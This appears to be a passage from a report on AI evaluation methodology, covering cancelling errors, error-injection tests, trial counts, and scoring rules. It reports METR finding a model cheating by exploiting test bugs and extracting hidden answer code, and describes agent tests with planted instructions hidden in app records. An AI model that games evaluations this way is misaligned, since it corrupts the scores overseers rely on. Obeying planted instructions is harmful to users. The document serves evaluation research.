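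Errors with a shared source can still cancel when that source changes. Suppose the estimator multiplies every distance by a number c, and the braking module divides by c, with both reading c from the same calibration file. Editing c changes both errors, but the final distance stays right. If each module keeps its own copy of c, editing only one copy makes the final distance wrong.

A car with no internal errors can also fail in the rain. If the rain multiplies every reading by 0.8/0.9, a perfect estimator would report 44.4 m and a correct braking module would use that figure unchanged, so the car would brake too early. But if the rain doubles the estimator's existing shortfall from 10% to 20%, a perfect estimator would stay accurate because it has no shortfall to double. Hidden errors add to the danger when a change in conditions acts on the errors themselves. In that case, large cancelling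 errors are more dangerous than small ones.

### Disturbing one error at a time

An evaluator can test whether a suspected cancellation survives new conditions as follows:

1. Choose changes that should affect one component and not the other, and record both components' outputs to check that they do.
2. Inject errors of several known sizes, in both directions, into one component's output.
3. Vary the inputs while keeping the task the same.
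4. Repeat every run, including runs with no change.
5. Compare the items where errors seem to cancel with similar items where they don't.

Injecting an error of known size can show whether the output changes by the right amount. If the evaluator adds 1 m to the estimator's output, the fixed-offset car's final distance rises by 1.11 m. Under the specification, it should rise by 1 m, so the test reveals the braking module's error even if nobody knows the true distance. The test wouldn't reveal the error in a module that always added 5 m, because an extra 1 m would still raise the final distance by 1 m.

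The response to injected errors depends on what happens to errors at that point:

| What happens to errors at that point | A small injected error | A large injected error |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed second error offsets the original one | The output changes | The output changes more |
| A later step corrects them | No change | No change, unless the correction has limits |
| The output doesn't use the result | No change | No change |
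| The output stage absorbs them | No change | The output changes once the error is large enough |
| There was no original error, and nothing corrects new ones | The output changes | The output changes more |

The first and last rows look the same, so injecting errors shows that nothing is correcting them but doesn't prove that two errors were cancelling. To prove cancellation, the evaluator still needs to correct each component alone and then both together.

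Varying the inputs shows whether the errors cancel only for particular values. In the pencil example, the model's product and its reading of the reserve were both 10 too low. If the boxes held 29 pencils instead of 24, the task would be the same, but the model might make a different multiplication error, or none, and the misread reserve would then make the answer wrong.

The comparison in the last step needs a fair baseline. Suppose a change lowers accuracy from 95% to 60% on items with suspected cancellation, and from 95% to 85% on the others. The extra drop of 25 points is evidence that the suspected items depend on a fragile balance between errors. But if the evaluator chose those items because the model once got them right, some would fail on a second attempt even without the change. The evaluator must therefore measure the 95% in new runs of the unchanged system. The two groups should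 also be equally difficult, because harder problems offer more chances for errors, and accuracy on them may fall more after any change.

### Errors inserted into written reasoning

In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) injected errors into the reasoning of seven models. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. A separate model, LLaMA 3.1 405B, then inserted a mistake, for example by moving a decimal point, replacing multiplication with division or changing "60% of" to "60% more than". The original model continued from the altered text as if it had written all of it, and LLaMA 3.1 405B graded the result against the known solution.

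These are the percentages of correct solutions on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on the harder MATH-500:

| Model | GSM8K, undisturbed | GSM8K, error inserted | MATH-500, undisturbed | MATH-500, error inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 45.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 57.8 | 25.4 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
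| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 91.9 | 90.0 |

Without R1, the average drop on GSM8K was 61.6 percentage points. Some models without special training in long reasoning still noticed inserted errors. In one problem, Eliza earns 1.2 times her usual rate for overtime, but the altered text had 1.5. LLaMA 3.3 70B calculated with 1.5, then wrote that the problem gave 1.2 and redid the calculation.

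QwQ recovered much less often when another model had written the opening, scoring 24.0% on GSM8K compared with 66.4% when it continued its own text. Silver and colleagues found that QwQ's self-checking depended on the style of the text it was continuing. R1 scored 87.0% even with another model's opening.

The same study tested varied inputs using problems from GSM-Symbolic, which keeps the structure of GSM8K problems but changes details. Without inserted errors, Command R7B scored 94% on the original problems and 85% on the variants, while the other six models' scores on the two sets differed by no more than 4 points. Most of these models' success therefore did not depend on the exact wording and numbers of the originals.

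Larger models generally recover better from errors in a partly completed solution. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models partly completed solutions to GSM8K problems, using 100 problems for each type of disturbance. A wrong calculation lowered accuracy by 18 points on average, but the effect varied widely between models. Ministral 3B fell from 80% to 22% and GPT-4o-mini from 98% to 73%, while GPT 5.2 fell from 99% to 92% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 98% to 99%. With 100 problems, differences of a few points may be due to chance.

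In their examples, models respond differently to the same kind of error. When the supplied text gave 42 + 14 as 54, GPT-4o-mini carried the error forward, halving 54 to get 27 instead of 28. When the text gave 40 − 7 as 89, Gemini 3 Flash called this a typo and used 33. Mistral Large also used 33, after proposing to correct any mistakes, but it never identified the wrong number, so a search of its text for an explicit correction would miss this one.

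A disturbance can also change the answer by an amount unrelated to its size. Aravindan and Kejriwal took a problem with the answer 45 and added a false claim that the problem's author thought 40 + 5 = 4. Ministral 8B didn't use the 4, but it reinterpreted the question and answered 60. An evaluator should therefore check that the answer changed by the amount the injected error would cause before treating the change as evidence about cancellation.

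Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) report the largest of these experiments in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They disturbed the reasoning traces of nine open-weight models at five points, in seven ways, including wrong steps, false facts, random characters and harmless paraphrasing. Each model then continued its own trace eight times. They used only problems that all nine models had solved before, including 600 in mathematics, so that failures would come from the disturbance. Most models almost always reached the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations, but the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worse. The results may not extend to problems the models can barely solve.

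A model's chance of passing a test depends on how many successes the test requires. A model with a 70% chance of success on each attempt has, over eight attempts, a 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once, an 81% chance of succeeding at least five times, and a 6% chance of succeeding every time. The 70% figure is the relevant one for someone who relies on a single answer.

Paraphrasing the reasoning changed none of its content but caused the most consistent drop in accuracy. The share of sentences expressing doubt about the preceding reasoning was about 15% in undisturbed traces and about 8% after paraphrasing. Von Recum and colleagues think the rewriting removed phrases such as "Wait" that help models find errors. Even a change that looks harmless can therefore weaken error correction, so evaluators should include such changes in their tests.

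Recovery from a disturbance depended mainly on which model finished the trace. When QwQ-32B took over, it reached the right answer in most of its attempts on 97–99% of problems, whichever of three models had started. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model took over, the figure was 65–68%. A wrong step also lengthened the traces of eight of the nine models by 9–32%, and irrelevant text from Wikipedia lengthened traces by 53–665%. A system that limits the length of reasoning may therefore recover less often than these tests suggest.

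### Why recovery isn't cancellation

These experiments mostly insert one error into sound reasoning and check whether the model still gets the right answer. If it does, the model either corrected the error or didn't use it. But when two errors cancel, the second doesn't depend on the first. If an evaluator changed the pencil solution's first result from 278 to 268 and nothing else changed, the solution would continue with 268 − 28 = 240 and give an answer of 48.

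Recovery can break a cancellation. Suppose a model detects and corrects each of two cancelling errors independently with probability q. The answer becomes wrong if the model corrects exactly one of them, which happens with probability 2q(1 − q). This probability is zero if the model never detects errors, 50% if it detects half of them and 18% if it detects 90%. A model that gets better at checking may therefore temporarily do worse on problems where its errors used to cancel, although it should do better on problems where a single error would have made the answer wrong.

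High recovery rates also don't guarantee that a model can find the errors it makes naturally. Silver and colleagues warn that errors inserted by another model may be unusually easy to spot. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), models trained on traces with artificial errors followed by corrections learned to correct artificial errors reliably, but not the errors they tended to make themselves, even on very simple tasks. An evaluator can reduce this problem by injecting wrong steps that the model itself wrote on other attempts at the same question.

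### When someone chooses the change

An adversary who can change one error without changing the other can make a previously accurate system fail. Ordinary use may not reveal this weakness, because the errors may have cancelled in all the conditions the system has been used in. The success rate under natural conditions also doesn't limit how often the system fails under attack, since an adversary can look for the rare conditions in which the errors stop cancelling and then produce them repeatedly.

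An adversary could make an error-free car fail by distorting its camera images, but the fixed-offset car would also fail if the adversary gave it a more accurate estimator. The new estimator would pass any test of its own accuracy, but the car would brake too late. Checking each part separately would reveal the danger only if someone found the braking module's error.

A mechanism that corrects errors has its own weaknesses. Someone who distorted the self-adjusting car's radar could make the braking module calculate a wrong correction factor and apply it to good camera readings. Because the correction depends on accurate radar, a security test should disturb both the radar and the camera, first separately and then together.

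### How many clean trials a claim needs

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. A system that fails with probability p in each trial has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of no failures in n trials, and this chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who report series of more than 30 patients without complications.

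| Failure rate the evaluator wants to rule out | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed to claim a failure rate below 1% from 299 to 473. Fixing the cause of that failure changes the system, so an evaluator who then ignores the failure should restart the count of trials.

The trials have to come from the conditions the claim covers. Suppose one stop in ten happens in rain and the car makes 300 stops without a failure. About 30 of those stops are in rain, so the evaluator can rule out a failure rate above about 10% in rain. Ruling out a rate above 1% in rain would take about 300 stops in rain. *CASPER* (2026), which concerns systems built on language models, recommends tracking performance over groups of related cases, because an overall average is too coarse and a single case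 is too fine. When evaluators suspect cancellation, the best groups are conditions in which one of the errors might change, such as rain, darkness or a new camera.

Repeated runs on the same problem aren't independent trials of the whole task. If a model always fails on one problem in 50, a set of 30 problems has a 55% chance of containing none of the problems it fails, and running each problem ten times doesn't change this. With 300 different problems, the chance falls to 0.2%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined near-zero failure rates that AI developers had reported and found that one came from repeated runs of a single task. It also notes that a failure rate of 0%, reported without the number of trials or a rounding rule, doesn't establish that there were no failures.

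The rarer a failure is, the more trials it takes to rule out, and the number soon becomes impractical. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) finds that a clean record is strong evidence against common failures but almost none against very rare ones. Kaur analyses tests for harmful outputs, but the mathematics applies to any kind of failure. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean trials. A claim that failures are this rare therefore has to rest partly on an explanation of why the errors keep cancelling, such as a proof that they must or a source they share.

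### When a better part makes the system worse

In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when engineers improve one model in a system of several. They define a self-defeating improvement as an update that makes a model better at its own task but worsens at least one model that uses its output, even after engineers retrain the later models.

The definition is strict because it takes retraining into account. Installing a perfect estimator in the fixed-offset car isn't a self-defeating improvement, because engineers could then set the braking module's multiplier to 1 and the car would again get 50 m.

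To explain how such failures arise, Wu and colleagues split up the later model's loss. Let L be its actual loss and L* the lowest loss that any system could achieve. L₁ is the lowest loss that any later model could achieve using the earlier model's output, and L₂ is the lowest for the type of later model that the engineers chose. Then

L − L* = (L₁ − L*) + (L₂ − L₁) + (L − L₂).

When one model's output feeds another, the system's error is the sum of three terms. The upstream error comes from what the earlier model's output lacks. The approximation error arises because the chosen type of later model is too simple or otherwise unsuitable. The estimation error comes from limited training data and imperfect training. Suppose these are 3, 1 and 3 percentage points, a total of 7. An update to the earlier model reduces the upstream error to 2 but makes the output harder for a simple model to use,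 which raises the approximation error to 3. The total rises to 8, so the system is worse even though the later model receives better input.

When two earlier models feed the later one, the upstream error also includes what Wu and colleagues call the compatibility error. The best version of one earlier model depends on the other, so improving the first can leave the second poorly matched to it.

The paper's constructed example has two models, u and v, that each classify points in a plane as red or green. A third model takes only their two outputs as input. The errors of u and v are anti-correlated, and the third model uses this to classify every point correctly. When an improved version replaces u, the third model can no longer separate the classes perfectly, even after retraining. The paper describes the improved version as making no errors, but a retrained third model could then classify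 every point correctly by copying its outputs, so the example works only if the improved version still makes some errors.

An example with distances shows how this can happen. Suppose u overestimates a distance by a varying amount z, with a standard deviation of 2 m, and v underestimates it by exactly z. A third model that averages their outputs always gives the right distance. Now suppose an improved u replaces the old one, and its errors have a standard deviation of only 1 m but are unrelated to v's. Even if the third model is retrained, the best it can do is weight u by 0.8 and v by 0.2, which raises the system's typical error from zero to 0.89 m.

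Wu and colleagues also found self-defeating improvements in a realistic system for detecting cars and pedestrians. Its first model compares pictures from two cameras and estimates disparity, which is how far each object shifts between the pictures. A fixed formula converts disparity to depth, which two other models use to detect the cars and pedestrians. Wu and colleagues trained one disparity model to minimise depth errors and another to minimise disparity errors. The second had a lower average disparity error, 1.21 instead of 1.28. But the retrained car detector's average precision, a score where higher is better, fell from 39.91 to 38.75. With a second type of car detector, the score fell from 33.64 to 32.78.

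They attribute these results to an increase in upstream error rather than to cancelling errors. The new disparity model was more accurate for objects within 20 m but less accurate beyond that, and most cars were far away. Its training had emphasised errors that mattered less to the car detector.

The pedestrian results had a different explanation. One detector's score fell from 34.42 to 27.64 with the new disparity model, although the evaluation covered only pedestrians within 20 m, where the new model was more accurate. Wu and colleagues suspected that noisier data on distant pedestrians had disrupted the detector's training. When they trained it only on nearby pedestrians, the new disparity model raised its score from 30.53 to 34.20, which supports their explanation.

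Supplying true disparities raised the first car detector's score to 68.06, so accurate input helped a great deal. The problem was where the new model's remaining errors fell. When a system gets worse after an upgrade, engineers should consider causes like this before concluding that errors used to cancel.

### Repairing and upgrading matched parts

If two errors do cancel, engineers should correct them together. The Patriot missile defence system shows what can happen when they don't. Its clock counted tenths of a second, and its software converted the count to seconds using a stored value of 0.1 that was too small by about one part in a million. According to Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), this error was nearly harmless at first because tracking a missile depends on the time between two radar pulses. Both times were too small by the same proportion, so the calculated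 interval between pulses one second apart was off by only about a millionth of a second.

Programmers later added a more accurate conversion, but not in all of the roughly half a dozen places where the program needed it, so the software sometimes subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one. After 100 hours of running, the difference was 0.34 seconds too long, and a Scud missile travels more than half a kilometre in that time. In February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia that had been running for over 100 hours failed to track a Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans.

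*Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the official account by the US government's auditors (GAO), attributes the failure to the inaccurate time conversion and doesn't discuss the partial repair. Skeel explains why an error shared by both times would matter, which the GAO report doesn't. He also mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, so correct tracking might not have prevented the deaths.

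The GAO account also shows the danger of leaving the operating range vague. The Patriot's designers expected it to run for only a few hours in one place. Two weeks before the attack, Israeli data showed a loss of accuracy after eight hours, which implied that tracking would fail after about 20. The army warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

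After replacing a part, engineers should also retrain or readjust the parts that depend on it, ideally together, though this is often difficult. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), a survey of systems with several AI components, explains that gradient descent usually can't adjust the whole system at once because no gradient passes between components such as separate language models and tools. *Optimas* (2025) instead gives each component its own reward, designed to agree with the whole system's result. Training the parts together on final results can still create new pairs of cancelling errors, so engineers should continue to check each part against a reference where they have one.

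Between repairs, all parts should stay at fixed versions, which can be hard when another company runs one of them. In a small manual test of Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that newer versions sometimes broke tasks that older ones had done correctly. One database function written with Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test the next. This suggests that something had changed without notice, although ordinary variation between runs might also explain it. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends choosing a fixed model version where the provider offers one, and testing again after even a minor update.

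The new test has to cover the whole system and check results item by item, because a better average can hide new failures. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared successive models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. With one set of instructions, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with human judges more often than version 3.1 did, but it misjudged 5.7% of the items that version 3.1 had judged correctly. In a larger system, each of these new errors could upset a balance with another part, though they aren't evidence of cancellation, since two models can simply make different mistakes. Returning to the old model can cause more new errors than the upgrade did, so engineers should test that step too.

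*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes running a fixed set of important cases whenever the model, its instructions, the retrieval method or the document collection changes substantially. A fixed set makes versions easy to compare, but engineers who keep adjusting a system until it passes are selecting for success on those cases, so they also need new cases from the whole operating range. To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, they need about 300 new trials without a failure after each change, because the earlier trials tested a different combination of parts.

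## How evaluations should score and report such answers

After checking a system's steps and testing it under changed conditions, an evaluator can score the same set of questions in several ways. Answer accuracy is the share of all items with a correct final answer, however the system reached it. Verified accuracy counts a correct answer only if it doesn't depend on an invalid step. Of two stricter rules, one counts an item only if the system gets every changed version right, and the other only if it gets the item right on every repeated attempt. The right choice depends on the decision the score has to support.

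### One test and four scores

Suppose a model answers 200 questions and gets 160 right. Readers check the written steps and find that 24 of the 160 correct answers depend on an invalid step. Answer accuracy is 160/200, or 80%, and verified accuracy is 136/200, or 68%.

The evaluator then runs the same questions again, and also runs a changed version of each one, with different numbers but the same task:

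| | Sound answers | Unsound answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the first time | 136 | 24 | 160 |
| Correct again on the same question | 134 | 21 | 155 |
| Correct again on the changed question | 129 | 9 | 138 |

The model answered both the original and the changed version correctly for 138 questions, or 69%. When the numbers in the question changed, 95% of the sound answers stayed correct, but more than half of the unsound ones became wrong. Most of the unsound answers had stayed correct when the same question was simply repeated. With only 24 unsound answers, the 95% confidence interval for the share that stay correct after the change runs from about 19% to 59%, but even the upper end is far below the rate for sound answers.

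The 68% and 69% scores are close by coincidence. They count different sets of questions, because seven sound answers failed on the changed questions and nine unsound ones stayed correct. Only 129 questions, or 64.5%, pass both tests.

The 80% means that the model should get about four in five similar questions right under the same conditions, with a confidence interval of about 74% to 85%. The 68% means that the written argument supports the answer about two thirds of the time, which matters to someone who will reuse the argument but doesn't predict how often the model will be right. The 69% is the share of questions the model got right both before and after one particular kind of change. Someone who will ask only the changed questions needs the model's accuracy on those, which also counts any it got right after failing the originals. If it did so on 6 of the 40 it first got wrong, that accuracy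 would be 144/200, or 72%.

If the unsound answers had stayed correct as often as the sound ones, about 23 of the 24 would have stayed correct, and the model would have been right both times on 76% of the questions. The invalid steps would not have predicted failure under this change. The errors may have been absorbed, the readers may have been wrong to flag them, or the model may not have used the steps it wrote. The errors might also really cancel, with something keeping them matched when the numbers change. The evaluator could credit the answers as successes for changes of this kind, though that wouldn't make the written arguments any more valid. To find out which explanation is right, the evaluator would still have to repair the errors one at a time.

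| Scoring rule | Result | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer accuracy | 80% | One run per question and an answer key | How the model reached the answer, and whether it would do so again |
| Verified accuracy | 68% | Expert time, or a judge with known error rates, to check the steps | Errors the model never wrote down |
| Right on both versions | 69% | New questions with their own answers, and a run for each | Changes that nobody tried |
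| Right on both attempts | 77.5% | A second run of every question | Errors that match in the same way each time |

The fixed-offset car can score 100% or 0%, depending on the scoring rule. On dry roads, its answer accuracy is 100%, and it is right on every repeat. Its verified accuracy is 0% because every distance depends on two invalid steps. Its score across variants is 100% if all the variants are dry and 0% if they always include a rainy one.

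The judge's mistakes also affect verified accuracy. If the 24 had come from a judge with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.6, the adjusted count would be 32 and verified accuracy would be 64%.

### Solving a task once and solving it every time

Evaluators who repeat a test k times often report both pass@k, which is pass@N with k attempts, and pass^k, the share of tasks the system solves every time. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) traces pass@k to a 2021 paper on code-writing models and pass^k to τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents.

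An agent's average success rate can differ greatly from the share of tasks it solves every time. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), an agent attempted the same 89 computing tasks eight times and succeeded 51.8% of the time on average. It solved 66 tasks at least once (74.2%) but only 23 every time (25.8%). If every attempt had had an independent 51.8% chance of success, the agent would have solved nearly all the tasks at least once and probably none all eight times. Instead, it was dependable on about a quarter of the tasks, failed every time on another quarter, and was erratic on the rest. A method for learning from its own mistakes raised the average by 12.2 points and nearly doubled the number of tasks solved every time, from 23 to 43.

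A single run can hide such differences between models. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 problems of one type in each of three runs, while GPT-6 Sol solved 24 at least once but only 16 every time. The confidence intervals for their first-run scores overlapped. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), the three systems tested scored 26 to 36 points lower on solving a programming task three times out of three than on solving it once.

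Changing the conditions can affect what a system is able to do, how consistently it does it, or both. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) measured the two separately, defining aptitude as a model's best-case performance and unreliability as the gap between its best and worst cases. When users revealed a task gradually over a conversation, the 15 models it tested lost a little aptitude and became much less reliable. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) later found a model whose average hardly changed in such conversations because its best runs improved while its worst runs deteriorated.

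Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, applied a similar split to agents that carry out tasks in simulated email, payment and shopping apps. They planted four everyday hazards in the apps:

- a message from someone other than the user asking the agent to change the task
- an instruction hidden in a record
- a request to make changes in an app that the task doesn't involve
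- an error message that leaves unclear whether an action went through

With all four present, the average pass rate of 16 models fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. For the 13 models that attempted each task four times, Lia and Dipta also report a floor, which is the share of tasks solved on every attempt, and a ceiling, which is the share solved at least once. Their invented example shows why the pass rate isn't enough. A model attempts ten tasks four times each and, with no hazards, solves nine of them every time and the tenth never. Three different kinds of loss then bring its pass rate down to 60%:

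| | Pass rate | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hazards | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Solves six tasks every time and four never | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Solves nine tasks sometimes, but none every time | 60% | 0% | 90% |
| Solves three every time, five sometimes and two never | 60% | 30% | 80% |

The second row shows a loss of capability, the third a loss of reliability, and the last a mixture of both. An engineer could steer users away from the four tasks in the second row, but in the third row nobody knows which attempt will fail.

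GPT-5.6 Sol's ceiling fell from 96% to 44%, and the gap between its floor and ceiling widened from 9 to 27 points, which means its floor fell from about 87% to about 17%. A narrow gap is good only when the floor is high. In the weakest model, the gap narrowed from 57 to 31 points only because the floor was already low and had little room to fall.

The ceiling also depends on the number of attempts. A model that solves a task 10% of the time has a 66% chance of failing four times in a row, and those failures would count as a loss of capability even though the model can still sometimes solve the task. Evaluators should state the number of attempts and compare floors and ceilings only when that number is the same.

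Lia and Dipta also graded the agents' conduct separately from the result, which is the closest agent tests come to verified accuracy. For example, an agent might repeat a payment after an unclear error message without checking whether the first one went through. If the app refuses the duplicate, the task can still end correctly, but the grader records the careless retry.

Running a system repeatedly is a poor test for cancelling errors when the same errors recur. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, reports both how often all of a system's attempts at a case agree and how often they are all correct. The difference between these rates is the share of cases where the system repeats the same wrong verdict. It reveals repeated errors that make the verdict wrong, but not errors that cancel in every attempt, because those attempts all give the right verdict and count as perfectly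 consistent.

### Answers that change while the total stays the same

Compressing a model can change many of its answers while barely changing its total score. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with compressed copies. On seven benchmarks, accuracy changed by no more than 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, two compression methods flipped 12–30% of answers.

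Dutta and colleagues attribute the balance between the flips to the gap in probability between the model's top two options. This gap was smaller on average when the model was wrong, so compression changed wrong answers more often. With one 4-bit method, Llama2-70b changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The higher rate for wrong answers offsets the fact that a random change is more likely to spoil a right answer than to fix a wrong one, because three of the four options are wrong.

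Suppose such a model gets 630 of 1,000 questions right before compression, and compression changes about 32 of the right answers and 49 of the wrong ones. If 40% of the changed wrong answers become right, the model gains about 20 right answers and loses 32. Accuracy falls by only 1.2 percentage points, although about 52 answers have switched between right and wrong.

Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough when the intended use closely resembles the benchmark. But they found that compressed models with many flips did noticeably worse at open-ended conversation, which the benchmarks didn't cover.

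Later research has extended the idea. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) describes one study of 802 altered copies of 19 models and another which found that moderate compression changed models' behaviour even when their accuracy looked the same. It also uses disagreement between two copies as a possible warning about a single answer, not only as a measure of the compression method. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) examined models converted to run on devices such as phones. In four vision models, restoring all the compressed operations to full precision repaired at least 95.7% of the flips, so the compression had caused nearly all of them.

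Some flips happen without compression, because restarting a model or processing questions in different batches can change its answers. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes work that measures this background rate and reports only the flips above it. The plain repeat in the 200-question example serves the same purpose.

Compressing a model can turn some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. These changes offset one another across questions, so they don't show that errors cancelled within any answer. But a compressed copy is a new version of a component, so evaluators should report how many answers changed in each direction.

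### How much the treatment of illegitimate success can matter

How an evaluation scores doubtful successes can change its result far more than in the 200-question example. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

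| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three. METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It relied partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

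The 24 unsound answers can be scored in the same three ways. Counting them as failures gives 68%, discarding them gives 77% (136/176), and counting them as successes gives 80%. The spread is much smaller, but here too the discarded items may differ from the others. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks.

A model whose errors cancel has done the task badly but still produced a correct result, which differs from cheating by copying a hidden answer, where the model hasn't done the task and may have made no errors. The US standards agency NIST explains that cheating makes a test less useful for adoption decisions because the score can rise without any improvement in the skill the test is meant to measure. Cancelled errors make a test less useful in this way only where they stop cancelling in real use.

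### Choosing a score for the decision

An organisation deciding whether to deploy a system should not count an untested cancellation as reliability, because nobody knows whether the errors will keep cancelling across the operating range. A cautious evaluator would therefore credit the model with 136 of the 200 answers before the retest. After the retest, the results on changed questions are better evidence than that guess, provided the changes represent the operating range.

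The required score also depends on who checks the output. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, notes that an agent with 90% accuracy may be suitable for assisting a person but inadequate for working alone. A person who can test each result will catch many failures, whatever caused them. But someone who only reads a plausible written solution may miss two errors that cancel out.

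Even an unreliable success is evidence that a model could help someone do harm, because an attacker can try many times and keep the attempt that works. A model with a 10% chance of producing a working method has an 88% chance of producing at least one in 20 attempts. A working method can do harm even if the model reached it through two mistakes that cancelled, so an evaluator who excluded such successes would underestimate the danger.

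This argument has limits. Pass@20 on a multiple-choice test is almost meaningless, because guessing nearly always succeeds at least once in 20 tries. The attacker also needs to recognise the successful attempt and be able to tolerate the failed ones. Success by cheating counts only if it would work outside the test. Extracting the answer to a chemistry question from a badly secured file doesn't show skill in chemistry, although it may show an ability to find weaknesses in computer systems.

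Current guidance supports choosing a score to suit the evaluation's purpose. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, an international AI measurement network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. For a dangerous capability, the worst case is the model's best performance. The paper also notes that counting any success in k attempts measures something different from averaging them.

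If an evaluator publishes the result of every attempt at every item, readers can calculate the score they need. A hospital could use the floor for a diagnostic system, while a security agency could use the ceiling for the same model's ability to find software flaws.

### Objections to each scoring rule

Scoring AI systems by verified accuracy seems to hold them to a standard we don't apply to people. We usually judge a taxi driver by safe arrivals and a chess player by wins, without asking either to justify every step in their thinking. This is a good reason not to make a valid route to the answer a condition of capability. Verified accuracy can be too harsh a measure for a system with a long record across its whole operating range, as the fixed-offset car's 0% shows.

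But people's results usually come with other evidence. A driver has passed a test and driven in different weather, and long experience with other drivers tells us roughly how this one will respond to a closed road. We also look beyond results when luck or changing conditions matter, as when an investor has had three good years in a rising market. An AI system may have a shorter record, and its failures may be less like ours, so the steps behind its answers can supply evidence that its results don't yet provide. Those steps matter less as the record covers more of the range of conditions the system will face.

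Answer accuracy gives lucky and skilful answers the same credit, which is the main complaint about it. This matters less in a large test, because unconnected errors rarely keep cancelling out. Accuracy misleads when something makes the errors cancel throughout the test but not in later use, and a larger test of the same kind wouldn't reveal that.

If a system must succeed on every variant, the result depends on how many variants the evaluator writes. A system with an independent 99% chance of success on each variant has only a 61% chance of getting all 50 right. An expert might fail such a test too. Evaluators should fix the number of variants in advance, draw them from the stated operating range, and report the success rate for each kind. They should require success on every variant only where one failure would be unacceptable.

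Requiring success on every repeat may penalise variation that a user could remove by majority voting. If a model is right 90% of the time on a question, the majority answer from three independent attempts is right 97% of the time. Someone who plans to use majority voting should therefore test the whole voting system. Voting won't help on questions where the model usually makes the same mistake, and it can make a wrong answer more consistent.

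### What a report should state

A report on answers that may depend on cancelling errors should give the reader six things. The entries below continue the invented 200-question example:

| What to report | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Operating range | Arithmetic word problems in English with whole numbers up to 1,000 |
| Component versions | The exact model and provider, its number format, the prompt, the sampling settings and any tools |
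| How people checked the steps | Two readers checked all 200 solutions and repaired each suspected cancelling error, alone and together |
| The checkers' error rates | They caught 46 of 50 errors planted in other solutions and wrongly flagged 2 of 100 sound ones |
| The share of each error fate | Of 210 errors, 110 were unused, 34 corrected, 8 absorbed, 12 cancelled and 46 propagated |
| Results under changes | 129 of 136 sound answers and 9 of 24 unsound ones survived new numbers; 134 and 21 survived a plain repeat |

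The error fates change how a reader should understand the 24 unsound answers. Suppose 6 of them depended on a pair of cancelled errors, 8 on one absorbed error each, and 10 on a true claim that the model hadn't justified. Cancellation then explains 6 of the 160 correct answers, or about 4%. A reader who saw only the drop from 80% to 68% might attribute three or four times as many to cancellation.

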